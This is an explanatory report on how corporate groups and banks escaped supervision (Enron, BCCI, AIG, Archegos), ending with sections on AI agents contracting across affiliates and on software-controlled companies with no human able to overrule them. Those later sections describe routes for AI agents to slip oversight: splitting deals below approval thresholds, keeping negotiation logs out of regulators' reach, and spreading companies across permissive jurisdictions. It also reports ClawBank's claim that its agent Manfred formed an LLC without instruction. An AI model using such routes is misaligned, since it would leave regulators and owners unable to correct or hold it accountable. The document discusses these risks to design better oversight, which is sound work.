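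As the Raptors failed, Enron announced a $544 million charge in October 2001 and cut shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion. On November 8 it said it would add Chewco, JEDI and the LJM1 entity to its past accounts. Enron's *Form 8-K* (2001) describes the main changes.

| $ million | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net income, as first reported | 105 | 703 | 893 | 979 |
| Net income, restated | 9 | 590 | 643 | 847 |
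| Year-end debt, as first reported | 6,254 | 7,357 | 8,152 | 10,229 |
| Year-end debt, restated | 6,965 | 7,918 | 8,837 | 10,857 |

The restatement, including the first nine months of 2001, cut net income by $586 million, or about a fifth. Adding the three entities accounted for $499 million of this, and the rest came from corrections that Enron had earlier treated as too small to matter. Enron filed for bankruptcy on December 2.

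Powers and colleagues couldn't establish why Chewco broke the 3 percent rule, which Enron had every reason to follow. If Enron had found an independent owner with $11.5 million, it might have lawfully kept around $700 million of debt off its balance sheet, so the rule itself was part of the problem. The investigating directors also had no power to compel outsiders to help. Fastow and Kopper refused to answer most questions, and the LJM partnerships wouldn't hand over documents, so leaving an entity outside the group had also kept its records from the parent's own investigators.

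### The rules after Enron

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, and the SEC then required companies to disclose important off-balance-sheet arrangements, including many guarantees. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which sets US accounting rules, changed the consolidation test in 2003. Under the new test, if an entity lacked enough equity to support itself, or its shareholders lacked real control, the firm that bore most of its expected losses or received most of its expected gains had to consolidate it. If those were two different firms, the one bearing the losses did.

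The new rule also raised the 3 percent threshold to 10 percent. Ratcliffe, in a *Journal of Accountancy* guide, stresses that passing 10 percent doesn't prove that an entity has enough equity. He lists guarantees, loans between affiliates and inflated management fees as signs that an entity depends on someone else. Chewco had the first two, along with a management fee nobody could explain. The rule also affected ordinary businesses such as the furniture maker La-Z-Boy, which began to consolidate several independent dealers that ran its stores.

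Firms still had an incentive to design contracts around numerical thresholds. In a report on off-balance-sheet arrangements, SEC staff (2005) described how firms wrote leases to fall just short of the threshold for recording a debt, and warned that new structures were emerging to avoid the 2003 rule too. FASB's *Accounting Standards Update No. 2009-17* (2009) replaced the main calculation with a judgment about who has both the power to direct the entity's most important activities and a significant stake in the results. This is close to the IFRS 10 test.

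Under IFRS 10, Enron would probably have had to consolidate Chewco. Chewco couldn't finance itself without Enron's support, and an Enron employee managed it, so Enron would have had to consider whether Chewco was acting on its behalf when the two shared control of JEDI. IFRS 10's test is based on judgment, which makes it harder to satisfy on paper alone, but it still depends on the auditor knowing about the side agreements, and Andersen apparently didn't.

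### When AI agents act for both companies

Suppose every company in a group has an AI agent that can buy services such as computing time, translation or credit checks from its affiliates' agents. A group run by people might have a few dozen written agreements that managers revise once a year, and an auditor can read them all. The agents could make thousands of small contracts a day, each below the amount that needs a manager's approval. An auditor would need software to add up related contracts before applying any limit.

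Periodic accounts would also be less informative, because agents could move work among group companies many times between two reporting dates, for good reasons such as spare capacity. Enron's sales to LJM around the ends of quarters already showed how misleading a balance on one date can be. An overseer would therefore need a continuous record of what moved.

The arm's-length rule would also be harder to apply if the same parent instructed both agents, because the price they agreed on would be weak evidence of what unrelated companies would pay. At Enron, people sometimes resisted. The employee negotiating with Chewco later told investigators he had thought Fastow was pushing him to settle too soon, and the head of Enron's research group said he had warned against the Rhythms deal. An agent might also flag a bad bargain, but somebody would have to design it to do so and then read the warning.

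A third affiliate, a cloud provider or an AI developer might hold the messages between the two companies' agents, while the companies themselves keep only an invoice. A regulator could then obtain every record the two companies have and still not learn how they reached the deal. A rule could require each company to keep its own copy of the messages, or at least a right to retrieve them, much as EU law gives a controller the right to audit its processor.

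Agents could also leave much better evidence than people do. The Enron investigators' lawyers interviewed more than 65 people and reviewed over 430,000 pages, yet nobody they interviewed could explain how Chewco had set its management fee or what work the fee covered. Agents' logs can record every message, payment and change to a contract, with the time of each. Software could match each sale in one company's log with the purchase in another's and report any mismatches. The logs might not reveal why an agent agreed to something, but they would show what it agreed to and did afterward. The companies would have to keep the logs, and the overseer would need a legal right to see both sides' logs.

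## How banks escaped supervision company by company, and how regulators responded

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) had about a million depositors when it collapsed in 1991. Regulators knew about most of the companies in its group, and several regulators had distrusted it for years. But no regulator supervised the whole group or was required to.

The Basel Committee, in which supervisors from leading economies set common standards, began after the German bank Herstatt failed in 1974. In 1975 its members agreed on principles, known as the Concordat, that split responsibility for supervising a bank's foreign business between the home supervisor, where the group's parent is based, and the host supervisor, where the branch or subsidiary operates. The home supervisor was mainly responsible for a branch's solvency because a branch is part of the bank itself, while the host supervisor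 was mainly responsible for a subsidiary's solvency because a subsidiary is a separate company.

The failure of Italy's Banco Ambrosiano in 1982 exposed a gap in this arrangement. Its Luxembourg holding company had borrowed heavily from foreign lenders. Luxembourg's officials didn't supervise the company because it was not legally a bank, and the Italian authorities refused to cover its debts. Supervisors then rewrote the Concordat as the Basel Committee's *Principles for the Supervision of Banks' Foreign Establishments* (1983), accepting that they could not be sure a bank was sound unless they examined all its business worldwide. The committee's *Authorisation Procedures for Banks' Foreign Establishments* (1983) added the aim that no foreign banking office should escape supervision, but BCCI stayed open for another eight years.

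### What each authority could see of BCCI

Agha Hasan Abedi, a Pakistani banker, founded BCCI in 1972. Senators John Kerry and Hank Brown, who investigated its collapse for the US Senate, concluded in *The BCCI Affair* (1992) that Abedi had designed the group to evade government control. In Britain, the judge Sir Thomas Bingham examined how the Bank of England, then the country's bank supervisor, had dealt with BCCI. The House of Commons debated his findings at length (Hansard, 1992).

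A holding company in Luxembourg owned two main banks. BCCI SA, also incorporated in Luxembourg, had 47 branches in 13 countries, including the group's British branches. BCCI Overseas, incorporated in the Cayman Islands, had 63 branches in 28 countries. The holding company's other subsidiaries and affiliates had another 255 offices. The group did little business in Luxembourg or the Caymans, and Abedi and his deputy, Swaleh Naqvi, ran it from London.

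In their chapter *The Regulators*, Kerry and Brown describe how little of the group each authority oversaw. The table also includes the two audit firms, because supervisors in many countries relied on auditors for information about banks.

| | Could see | Could not see, or did not look at |
|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg's supervisor | The holding company and BCCI SA | The 98 percent of the group's activity outside Luxembourg; it had no right to BCCI's records in Britain |
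| Cayman authorities | The license of BCCI Overseas | How the bank behaved, since they barely regulated the banks they licensed |
| Bank of England | BCCI's British branches and, if it chose to look, the London head office | Business outside Britain, which it considered the job of Luxembourg and the Caymans |
| US Federal Reserve | Applications to buy American banks | Most of what BCCI's own US offices did, because individual states licensed them |
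| Ernst & Whinney | The holding company and BCCI SA | BCCI Overseas |
| Price Waterhouse | BCCI Overseas | The rest of the group, until it took over the whole audit in 1987 |

BCCI's overseers saw dozens of separate companies, but its managers ran them as a single business and paid little attention to the boundaries between them. Kerry and Brown report in *BCCI's Criminality* that the liquidators found the group had in many ways acted as one entity, often without recording which company was responsible for a transaction. Masihur Rahman, BCCI's chief financial officer, later testified that anyone who knew only one company's side of an internal transaction had half a picture.

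The managers used this difference to hide losses. New York prosecutors found that BCCI moved assets and liabilities between its banks to conceal its true condition. It also routed money through ICIC, a separate Cayman group that insiders called a bank within a bank. If money from ICIC covered a bad loan at BCCI, an auditor who saw only BCCI's books might think the borrower was repaying. An auditor with both sets of books could have seen where the money came from. So a supervisor who oversaw only BCCI's legal group would still have missed part of the fraud, just as Enron's accounts left out Chewco.

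### Early warnings

In the mid-1970s, John Heimann, then New York State's bank regulator, showed that an outsider could act against BCCI without finding its fraud. A young man with little money of his own had applied to buy a New York bank with BCCI's backing. Heimann stopped the application because he could not establish the financial condition of BCCI, which had two auditors, no central regulator and no consolidated accounts.

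The Bank of England was less firm. In 1978 it stopped BCCI from opening more British branches, and in 1980 it refused to recognize BCCI as a full bank but still licensed it to take deposits. Bingham thought this was wrong. He concluded that the Bank was "not only entitled but obliged" to refuse a license if a group's structure kept it from finding out how the business worked. Anthony Nelson, the Treasury minister who opened the debate, replied that nobody had concrete evidence of malpractice at the time. He also pointed out that the law let the Bank rely on a foreign supervisor's authorization.

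By 1985 Luxembourg's officials were uneasy about being responsible for a group they could not inspect. They suggested turning BCCI's British business into a separate British company, which would have made the Bank of England the lead regulator. The Bank discouraged the idea. Brian Quinn, one of its executive directors, later explained to MPs, "You become lead regulator of an organisation you believe you can regulate."

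In December 1985, Bank of England examiners spent a week at BCCI's offices at 100 Leadenhall Street in London. One of them reported that the real head office occupied six floors there, that its managers were running assets of $15 billion, and that the Bank was in effect BCCI's main supervisor. He suggested offering BCCI a better British license if it moved its head office elsewhere. By then the Bank had discovered that it could see far more of BCCI's business than its formal role suggested, but some of its staff wanted less access.

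BCCI's treasury, the department that invested its spare cash, had also lost so much money that the company's capital was almost gone. The treasury then moved from London to Abu Dhabi. Kerry and Brown criticize the Bank of England for not objecting, while Nelson told MPs that the Bank had insisted on the move. Either way, the move put an important part of the business farther from the authority best placed to examine it.

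### Secret ownership in the United States

American regulators did not want BCCI to own an American bank, so it used nominees, people who held shares in their own names on its behalf. In 1981 CCAH, a company with a group of Middle Eastern shareholders, asked the Federal Reserve for permission to buy Financial General Bankshares, a Washington banking group later renamed First American. Officials suspected that BCCI was behind the bid. The shareholders and their lawyers assured them that BCCI was not financing or directing the purchase, and the Federal Reserve approved it. The assurances were false. BCCI had lent heavily against the shares and controlled them.

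Other parts of the US government had some of the missing information. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, knew more about BCCI's use of nominees but inadvertently failed to pass it on. By 1985 the CIA had learned of the secret purchase and told the Treasury and the Comptroller's office, but the Federal Reserve, the agency that supervised First American, received no such report. Kerry and Brown suggested a shared federal database of applications, examination reports and audits for every regulated bank.

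BCCI's secret ownership of First American was a different problem from the division of authority in Europe. Even a single group supervisor with full powers would have had to discover that First American belonged to the group. Regulators had a list of First American's shareholders, but it didn't reveal BCCI's ownership because the people on it lied about whom they represented.

### The college of supervisors

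After failing to find another authority willing to take the lead in supervising BCCI, Luxembourg pressed for a college of supervisors. A college is a standing group of authorities that each oversee part of the same bank and meet to compare what they know. The original members were Britain, Luxembourg, Spain and Switzerland, and Hong Kong joined in 1989. Luxembourg and Britain accepted that a college was worse than having one supervisor for the whole group.

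The college did not meet until 1988. At its first meeting, the members heard about very large loans to a few borrowers, including CCAH's shareholders. Bingham found that they neither examined the loans in detail nor asked for a timetable to reduce them. The members also discussed admitting the Caymans and perhaps the United States. Naqvi objected that a college that large would be unmanageable and said he wanted a single consolidated supervisor. It was a good argument, but Kerry and Brown suspect he wanted to keep out American officials, who would have recognized the CCAH loans at once.

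In the spring of 1989 Price Waterhouse told the college that some of the largest borrowers were not even paying the interest on their loans. No member demanded specific action, and Price Waterhouse approved the accounts again. The college had improved the flow of information, but it could not make decisions for its members, and each could still treat the problem as another member's responsibility.

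### The rescue and the closure

In April 1990 Price Waterhouse reported to the Bank of England that some of BCCI's transactions were "false and deceitful" and that it could not yet tell how far the fraud went. The Bank chose to keep BCCI open. Abu Dhabi's government, by then the main shareholder, agreed to put in $1.2 billion and guarantee the losses. BCCI's headquarters, senior officers and records moved to Abu Dhabi, where American and British investigators later struggled to reach them.

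Robin Leigh-Pemberton, the Bank's governor, defended this decision before a committee of MPs. He argued that the evidence in 1990 pointed to individual acts of fraud, and that if the Bank closed every bank where it found one, there would be fewer banks. The Bank also could not warn depositors, because a hint from it would have destroyed BCCI. Any supervisor faces this dilemma, since publishing a suspicion can cause the collapse the supervisor is trying to prevent. But the Bank could still have shared its suspicions privately with other supervisors. Kerry and Brown found that it withheld information about the CCAH loans from the Federal Reserve, which delayed a full American investigation by about eight months.

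The Bank also provisionally agreed to a plan to divide BCCI into three separate banks in London, Abu Dhabi and Hong Kong, with Abu Dhabi's government owning most of each. Each bank would have had a clear local supervisor, but again nobody would have been responsible for supervising all three.

Robert Morgenthau, the New York district attorney, had been investigating BCCI since 1989. His office alerted the Federal Reserve to the loans behind First American, and by mid-1991 it was weeks away from indicting BCCI. On June 22, 1991, Price Waterhouse gave the Bank of England a draft report, code-named Sandstorm, that described large-scale fraud and manipulation of accounts going back to 1976. The Bank of England led a coordinated international closure of BCCI on July 5. Kerry and Brown give Morgenthau more credit than they give any bank supervisor. He was not responsible for BCCI's soundness, so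 he had no rescue to protect.

BCCI owed its creditors more than £10 billion, according to Leighton's *Rounding up the black sheep*. Its 25 British branches alone held deposits of £1.85 billion. In 1992 Nelson told MPs that creditors could expect to recover 30 to 40 percent of their money. The liquidators pooled the assets of the Luxembourg and Cayman banks so that the two banks' creditors wouldn't compete for them. After two decades, the liquidators had recovered much more than Nelson had predicted.

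Accountancy Age's *BCCI* reports that a disciplinary body found that Price Waterhouse's Cayman audits for 1987 to 1989 had failed to properly disclose the link between BCCI and ICIC. The firm paid a £150,000 fine and £825,000 in costs. According to the same source, it replied that BCCI had deceived it and that the disciplinary body had not found that the accounts failed to give a true and fair view.

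How much of this was due to the group's structure is debatable. Luxembourg's officials lacked access, which was a structural problem, but the Bank of England could enter the head office whenever it liked, and Bingham thought it already had the powers it needed. He also thought that insisting firmly on a simpler structure might have prevented some of the fraud or exposed it much earlier, though he acknowledged this was speculation. The structure probably mattered most because it gave each authority a respectable reason to leave the problem to another.

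### The new rules

Within months, Congress passed the Foreign Bank Supervision Enhancement Act of 1991, which barred a foreign bank from entering the United States unless its home country supervised it on a consolidated basis and it agreed to give American regulators the information they wanted. The act also gave the Federal Reserve the power to examine any foreign bank's US offices. Kerry and Brown warned that the law didn't go far enough, because a bank could still choose a home country with a weak supervisor or strict secrecy laws.

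In July 1992 the Basel Committee turned parts of the Concordat into firmer requirements. The Basel Committee's *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992) set out four:

- A home supervisor capable of consolidated supervision must oversee every international bank and banking group.
- Both the home and the host supervisor must agree before a bank opens an office or subsidiary abroad.
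- Home supervisors must have the right to gather information from their banks' foreign offices.
- A host that finds any of these standards unmet may restrict the bank or keep it out.

The Committee could not compel countries to act, so the standards relied on host countries' power to keep banks out. A bank from a poorly supervised country would lose access to the world's main financial centers unless a host country chose to admit it and supervise its local operations itself.

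The standards also dealt with the Bank of England's excuse. If the usual division of responsibility didn't suit a particular group, for example because its managers worked in a third country, a supervisor that noticed this had to start talks about who should take the lead. A supervisor that said nothing accepted its usual responsibilities. Under this rule, the Bank would have had to raise the question with Luxembourg once it had the examiner's report from Leadenhall Street, rather than simply hope that BCCI would move.

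The Committee was less ambitious about information sharing. It concluded that supervisors would still have to decide case by case what to tell one another, but should make their best efforts to share information, especially about documented allegations of fraud. Problems soon appeared in practice, and the Basel Committee (1996) worked with supervisors from offshore financial centers on a report with 29 recommendations for overcoming obstacles to cross-border supervision.

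Bingham had also called for changes to European law, and the European Union adopted several of them in a 1995 directive often called the post-BCCI directive. It required a bank to have its head office in the same member state as its registered office, so a bank could no longer register in Luxembourg and run its business from London. Authorities had to refuse a license if the bank's "close links" with other people or companies would prevent effective supervision. A close link existed where one party controlled another or held at least 20 percent of its votes or capital, so the test covered some companies outside the legal group. The directive also required auditors to report serious problems to the supervisor, and it let supervisors share confidential information with more kinds of authority.

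### The parts of consolidated supervision

The current international standard is the Basel Committee's *The Core Principles and assessment criteria* (2024), which contains 29 principles for bank supervisors. Five parts closely match what was missing at BCCI.

One home supervisor is responsible for the whole banking group. It must understand the group's structure, including its non-banking businesses, and monitor its activities worldwide. It must also supervise each bank on its own, because a subsidiary can be close to failure even when the group's combined figures look healthy. If the group has large foreign operations, the home supervisor sets up and runs a supervisory college, so the college supports the lead supervisor rather than replacing it.

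The supervisor can demand reports that bear on the bank's condition from any company in the wider group. It collects all the companies' figures for the same dates, which makes it harder to move a loss from one company to another just before each one reports. It must verify what it receives, through its own inspections or outside experts. It can also see records held by the bank's service providers, which would matter where an affiliate or a contractor runs the computers.

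Licensing authorities can refuse a bank whose group structure is opaque. Before granting a license, the authority must satisfy itself that the ownership and management of the whole group will not hinder supervision. It must also identify the bank's beneficial owners, the humans who ultimately own or control it. These tests continue after licensing. If a group later changes in a way that obstructs supervision, the supervisor can limit what the group does or where it operates, and can close its foreign offices.

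*Limits on internal exposures.* An internal exposure is the amount a bank could lose on loans, guarantees or other dealings with its own affiliates. The supervisor sets standards for these dealings and can ring-fence the bank, which means stopping affiliates from taking money out of it or otherwise endangering it.

*Information-sharing agreements.* Home and host supervisors must share information about the group's main risks and their own assessments of the group. They need arrangements such as signed memoranda and confidentiality agreements in place before a crisis begins. A supervisor who receives confidential information may use it only for supervision and must resist attempts to obtain it for other purposes.

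These powers are broad, but they have drawbacks that are easy to overlook. A home supervisor needs staff who understand every major business in the group and can visit its foreign offices. Everyone else also relies on the home supervisor, so its mistakes spread. Supervisors faced both problems in the 2008 financial crisis.

### The SEC's voluntary programme

In 2002 the European Union decided that foreign financial groups operating there needed a home supervisor that oversaw the whole group to a standard comparable to the EU's own. Five large American investment banks had no such supervisor: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. The SEC supervised their US brokerage subsidiaries, but no law gave it authority to supervise the parent companies.

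In 2004 the SEC offered the banks a voluntary arrangement that became the Consolidated Supervised Entities programme, and all five joined. A parent that agreed to group-wide supervision could use its own risk models to calculate how much capital its brokerage subsidiary needed, which usually lowered the amount. In return, the parent would report its finances, keep enough capital and cash for the group, and let SEC staff examine affiliates that the SEC had never supervised.

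None of the five banks in the SEC's voluntary supervision programme survived 2008 as an independent investment bank. In March, Bear Stearns' reserve of cash and easily sold assets fell from about $18 billion to $2 billion in four days as lenders and clients withdrew. JPMorgan Chase bought the bank with the help of a Federal Reserve loan of about $29 billion. In September, Lehman went bankrupt, Merrill Lynch agreed to sell itself to Bank of America, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley became bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, ended the programme that month and said that "voluntary regulation does not work". He explained that the SEC had no explicit legal power to make the parent companies report or hold capital, and that a bank could leave the programme whenever it wished.

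A review by the SEC's inspector general found that SEC staff had noticed Bear Stearns's heavy borrowing, concentration in mortgages and poor risk management, but did not make the bank correct them. Bear Stearns still met the programme's capital requirements when it collapsed. The cash requirements assumed that a bank could always borrow against good collateral, but in March 2008 lenders refused to lend even with such collateral.

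So the SEC had much of the information that BCCI's supervisors had lacked, but its powers were weak and it used the wrong test. Compulsory supervision would have corrected only the weak powers. Citigroup was under the Federal Reserve's compulsory supervision throughout and still needed $45 billion of public capital.

Lehman's bankruptcy also showed why supervisors still need to watch each company in a group. Lehman had nearly 3,000 companies, and its New York parent managed the group's cash, collecting it at night and sending it out in the morning. When the parent failed, the money for the London subsidiary did not arrive, and the subsidiary failed the same day. A consolidated report could show that the group had cash, but not that a particular subsidiary would have none if the parent stopped paying.

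### AIG and a supervisor in name

American International Group (AIG) was one of the world's largest insurers, with assets of about $1 trillion. State officials supervised each of its American insurance companies separately. AIG also owned a small savings bank, which under US law made the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), an agency that mostly oversaw mortgage lenders, the supervisor of the whole group. European authorities accepted the OTS in that role. On paper, then, AIG had a group-wide supervisor, which BCCI had lacked.

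The danger came from AIG Financial Products, a subsidiary of about 400 people with offices in Connecticut and London. It sold credit default swaps, in which it collected regular fees and promised to pay if a bond or loan defaulted. By the end of 2007 it had sold this protection on about $527 billion of assets, including some $78 billion of complex securities, many backed by risky mortgages. The parent company guaranteed the subsidiary's obligations, and buyers trusted the guarantee because AIG had a high credit rating. Many contracts required AIG to hand over cash as collateral if its rating or the value of the securities fell.

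When both fell, AIG could not raise the cash. On September 16, 2008, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion, and total government commitments later reached about $182 billion. AIG lost $99 billion that year but eventually repaid the government in full.

OTS staff had examined the group and had the authority to examine Financial Products. But they saw their main job as protecting the savings bank, and they had little experience with derivatives. John Reich, the agency's director until early 2009, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that even in September 2008 he had no idea how large AIG's liability on the swaps was. His successor, Scott Polakoff, accepted that the agency had been responsible for supervising the group and had not foreseen how much risk was building up. Congress abolished the OTS in the reforms that followed.

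AIG also lost money through contracts between its own companies. Its life insurers lent out their bonds in return for cash, and an affiliate pooled the cash and invested much of it in mortgage securities. Each insurer's state supervisor could see that company's loans, but judging the danger required seeing the whole pool. The investments lost about $20 billion in 2008.

A regulator's formal title is therefore weak evidence that it can do the job. Under the 1992 Minimum Standards, host supervisors were supposed to check a home supervisor's practical ability as well as its legal powers. In AIG's case, the European authorities had accepted an agency that had the powers but did not understand the business that brought the group down.

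### Archegos and the limits of group supervision

Archegos Capital Management, which invested Bill Hwang's fortune, collapsed in March 2021 and cost banks more than $10 billion. This happened because several unrelated banks had dealt with Archegos and each saw only its own part of what the firm owed, not because Archegos had spread its activities over a corporate group.

Archegos made most of its bets through total return swaps. A bank typically bought shares and held them in its own name. It paid Archegos any gain in their price, and Archegos paid the bank for any loss. Archegos had to deposit only part of the shares' value as security. American rules required large shareholders to disclose their stakes, but these swaps did not count as stakes, so the public saw only that several banks owned a lot of the same shares.

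Within a year, Hwang's capital grew from about $1.5 billion to more than $35 billion, and his positions reached about $160 billion. He concentrated them in a few companies, and at one point had exposure to more than half of the freely traded shares of the media company ViacomCBS. If he could not pay, every bank would need to sell the same shares at the same time, but a bank holding only a tenth of his position might have thought the shares would be easy to sell.

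ViacomCBS announced a sale of new shares on March 22, 2021, and its share price fell by more than half that week. On March 25 Archegos told its banks that it had only $9 billion to $10 billion of capital left to support about $120 billion of positions. The banks could not agree on an orderly way to sell, and some began selling immediately. Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion, Nomura about $2.9 billion, and Morgan Stanley and UBS about $900 million each. Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank sold early and lost little or nothing.

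Each of these banks had a supervisor for its whole group. A more powerful supervisor for Credit Suisse would have seen more of that bank, but no more of Nomura's business with Hwang. Someone needed to keep a record of each client's total positions across all the banks. Overseeing an AI agent with accounts at several companies would require the same kind of record, whether or not those companies shared an owner.

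When the banks asked Archegos about its positions elsewhere, its staff lied. In 2024 a jury convicted Hwang of fraud and market manipulation. But knowing about those positions would not have prevented every bank's mistakes. Lawyers who investigated for Credit Suisse's board found that the bank's exposure to Archegos had far exceeded its internal limits for months, and that managers had failed to act on warnings.

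Since November 2021, US rules have required dealers to report swaps like Hwang's to central databases that the SEC can search. Europe had started collecting similar reports years earlier, and its markets authority later used them to trace how part of Archegos's position had grown. The reports let officials combine one client's trades across many banks without relying on what the client tells them. They help only if the banks identify the client in the same way and an official looks at the total before the client fails.

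## Whether an AI agent can control a company today

News about AI agents and companies tends to mix up three situations. An agent may file the papers that create a company, or it may run a company that a human owns. In the third, a company has no human owner or controller, so software makes its decisions and no person inside it can overrule them.

Filing company forms is clerical work that websites and assistants have done for years, and it doesn't give them control of the companies. An agent that runs a company has real power, since it may set prices, choose suppliers and make payments. But the owner can still replace it, and courts and regulators know whom to approach when something goes wrong. Markovic (2026) points out in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* that the owner can't simply blame the software in California, where, since January 1, 2026, a defendant who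 developed, modified or used an AI may not argue that it caused the harm on its own. If a company has no human owner or controller, the authorities have nobody to question or imprison.

An AI agent can't own anything in its own name. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), no AI system has yet received legal personhood, and a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) finds an apparent consensus that software can't be an "agent" in the common-law sense, meaning someone who acts for another with legal authority. An AI agent therefore has to work through a person or company to hold property or make contracts.

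### Bayern's argument

In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, Bayern (2019) defends his 2014 claim that an LLC can give software most of the practical powers of a legal person. Corporation law prescribes much of how a corporation makes decisions, but LLC law leaves most of this to the operating agreement, a private contract that sets the company's internal rules. The agreement could commit the company to do whatever a particular program decides. If the only human member then left, the agreement would still apply, and the program could in effect make contracts, own property and sue through the company.

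The program wouldn't have to be very capable. Bayern's examples include an online broker of cloud computing, perhaps with a lawyer on retainer to answer lawsuits. Regulators could still restrict the company, people could sue it and the state could seek its dissolution, but no human inside the company could tell the software to stop.

Bayern argues that even if a state requires every LLC to have a member, that member can be another company, so two LLCs could be each other's only members. Humans could also remain as members under an agreement that makes it practically impossible for them to overrule the software. An overseer therefore can't tell from a list of members whether a human controls the company. The overseer would need a right to see the operating agreement, which companies don't normally file with the state. It would then have to trace the ownership until it found a human with the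 power to change that agreement.

### Objections from company law

The lawyer Matthew Scherer doubts that the statutes allow any of this. Under the uniform act that many states have copied, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members, and New York normally allows 180 days to bring in a new member. Bayern answers that an operating agreement can change the period. He adds that dissolution only starts the process of closing a company, which may take years. This is weak support for a lasting business, because a company that is closing is meant to settle its affairs.

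Scherer also notes that New York defines an LLC as an organization of "one or more persons". Bayern thinks this definition can't override the sections that let an LLC exist for a time without members. Virginia lets people form an LLC with no members and sets no default deadline for adding one. But such provisions mainly serve shelf companies, which lawyers prepare in advance for later customers. The legislators presumably expected human members to join later, and a judge could read the law that way.

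Scherer objects more broadly that courts would find the result absurd. Bayern asks how the question would reach a court. Suppose a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000, and the neighbors find out eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000. It isn't clear what legal wrong they have suffered, or who should get the house if the judge dissolves the company. This is a good argument against undoing past sales, but a judge could let the sale stand and still order the company to close. A regulator or tax authority would also have a better claim to bring the case than a neighbor.

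No court appears to have ruled on a company arranged this way. Scherer seems to accept that little would stop someone from setting one up, so the dispute is mostly about what would happen after an authority noticed.

Corporations look harder for software to control. Section 141(b) of Delaware's corporation law requires every director to be a natural person, and Bayern concluded from such rules that a corporation couldn't run without humans. LoPucki disagreed, because section 141(a) lets a corporation's charter provide for management by someone other than a board. To test this, he formed BA 230 Corporation with a charter that gave it no board and made an LLC its manager. Delaware's secretary of state accepted the filing. That is some evidence for LoPucki's reading, but a filing office doesn't settle what the law means, and a court might still require human directors.

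At least four US states have prohibited AI personhood. Markovic reports that, according to a study by Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, these bans offer little protection. The legal person would be an ordinary company run by software, not the software itself.

### LoPucki's three problems

Bayern saw few drawbacks in such companies, partly because software can already do nearly as much with the help of one willing human. LoPucki thinks the human makes an important difference, because almost anyone would refuse to do some things and a human can go to prison. Someone who wants ten copies of a human-run company must either recruit more people or put the same person in charge of all ten, which gives a court a reason to treat them as one. Software can control any number of companies without either difficulty.

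LoPucki describes three obstacles to preventing software from controlling companies. One, which he calls dispersion, is that hundreds of states and countries offer thousands of types of company, and he believes software could lawfully control most of them. If one legislature barred software from controlling its LLCs, people could use another type of company or form one elsewhere.

Mobility is the ease with which companies, their assets and the software can move. A company can form in one jurisdiction and do business in almost any other, while the law of the place where it formed still governs its internal affairs. LoPucki imagines ten jurisdictions that are each 90 percent likely to ban companies run by software. If an agent had a company in each, one would survive on average. If the decisions were independent, the chance that at least one jurisdiction would allow such companies is 1 − 0.9¹⁰,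 or about 65 percent.

Governments often don't know who controls the companies they register, and in those cases they also can't tell whether any human does. LoPucki cites an experiment in which the political scientist J.C. Sharman and his colleagues sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 company-formation firms in 181 countries. Almost half of the firms didn't ask for proper identification, and 22 percent asked for no identity documents at all.

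### Can the system be fixed?

LoPucki thinks governments would need to regulate the design of advanced AI directly, ban software from controlling companies, make every company reveal its beneficial owners, and trace money across borders in real time. He doubts that they will. Governments compete for the revenue from registering companies, so a state that added restrictions would lose customers to states that didn't. In the mid-2000s, registering companies brought in more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue.

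Events in Argentina fit this prediction. On May 29, 2026, its government sent Congress a bill to rewrite the country's company law, according to Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*. In June, President Javier Milei proposed a "non-human corporation", which could have human shareholders but wouldn't need them, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*. Milei hopes to attract AI businesses. Delaware is also considering a law that would let AI agents manage companies, according to Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026).

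The Argentine bill may be less radical than its publicity suggests. The Next Web (2026) cites legal commentary that the bill keeps a "human floor", because directors would still have to answer for any AI they set up or oversee. Presidencia de la Nación, the Argentine president's office, told critics that an AI company would be subject to the law exactly as any other company is. But other companies obey the law partly because the people in them can be punished, and that deterrent would be missing if no human were in charge.

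LoPucki may also be too pessimistic because he gives too little weight to the places where a company does business. After BCCI, countries could refuse entry to a bank that nobody supervised as a whole, without having to rewrite Luxembourg's company law. Hoel and Aguirre similarly suggest that the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, update its rules so that banks turn away companies with no human in control. LoPucki stresses that software needs a company largely to gain access to ordinary commerce, including bank accounts. The rule would therefore affect companies from permissive jurisdictions too, although it would have less effect on those that used only cryptocurrency.

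In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) proposes treating software whose owner nobody can find somewhat like abandoned property. Whoever first gained access to it and took custody would become its owner and owe tax on what it earned. If the software was harmful or worth too little to attract anyone, the government or a charity could offer a bounty. This would give the authorities someone to deal with, but only after somebody had found the software and taken control of it.

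### Manfred and Aineko LLC

The best-known attempt to have an agent form its own company came from ClawBank, a project that builds financial tools for AI agents. On May 1, 2026, it announced that its agent Manfred had formed a company without direct instruction. JBizNews reports that ClawBank cited the registration of Aineko LLC in Ohio. ClawBank also said Manfred had obtained an employer identification number, which US businesses use for tax purposes.

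Justice Conder, ClawBank's founder, is the human behind the project. He built it through his company Fraction Software, in Kent, Ohio, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026). Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* reports that Conder called Manfred's achievement a first "to the company's knowledge".

A registration can show that Aineko exists, but not that Manfred controls it. Ohio asks for an LLC's name and a local agent to receive legal papers, but not for a list of owners. The filing also wouldn't show whether a person or software filled in the form. Only ClawBank's own statements support the claims that Manfred acted without instruction and that no human took part.

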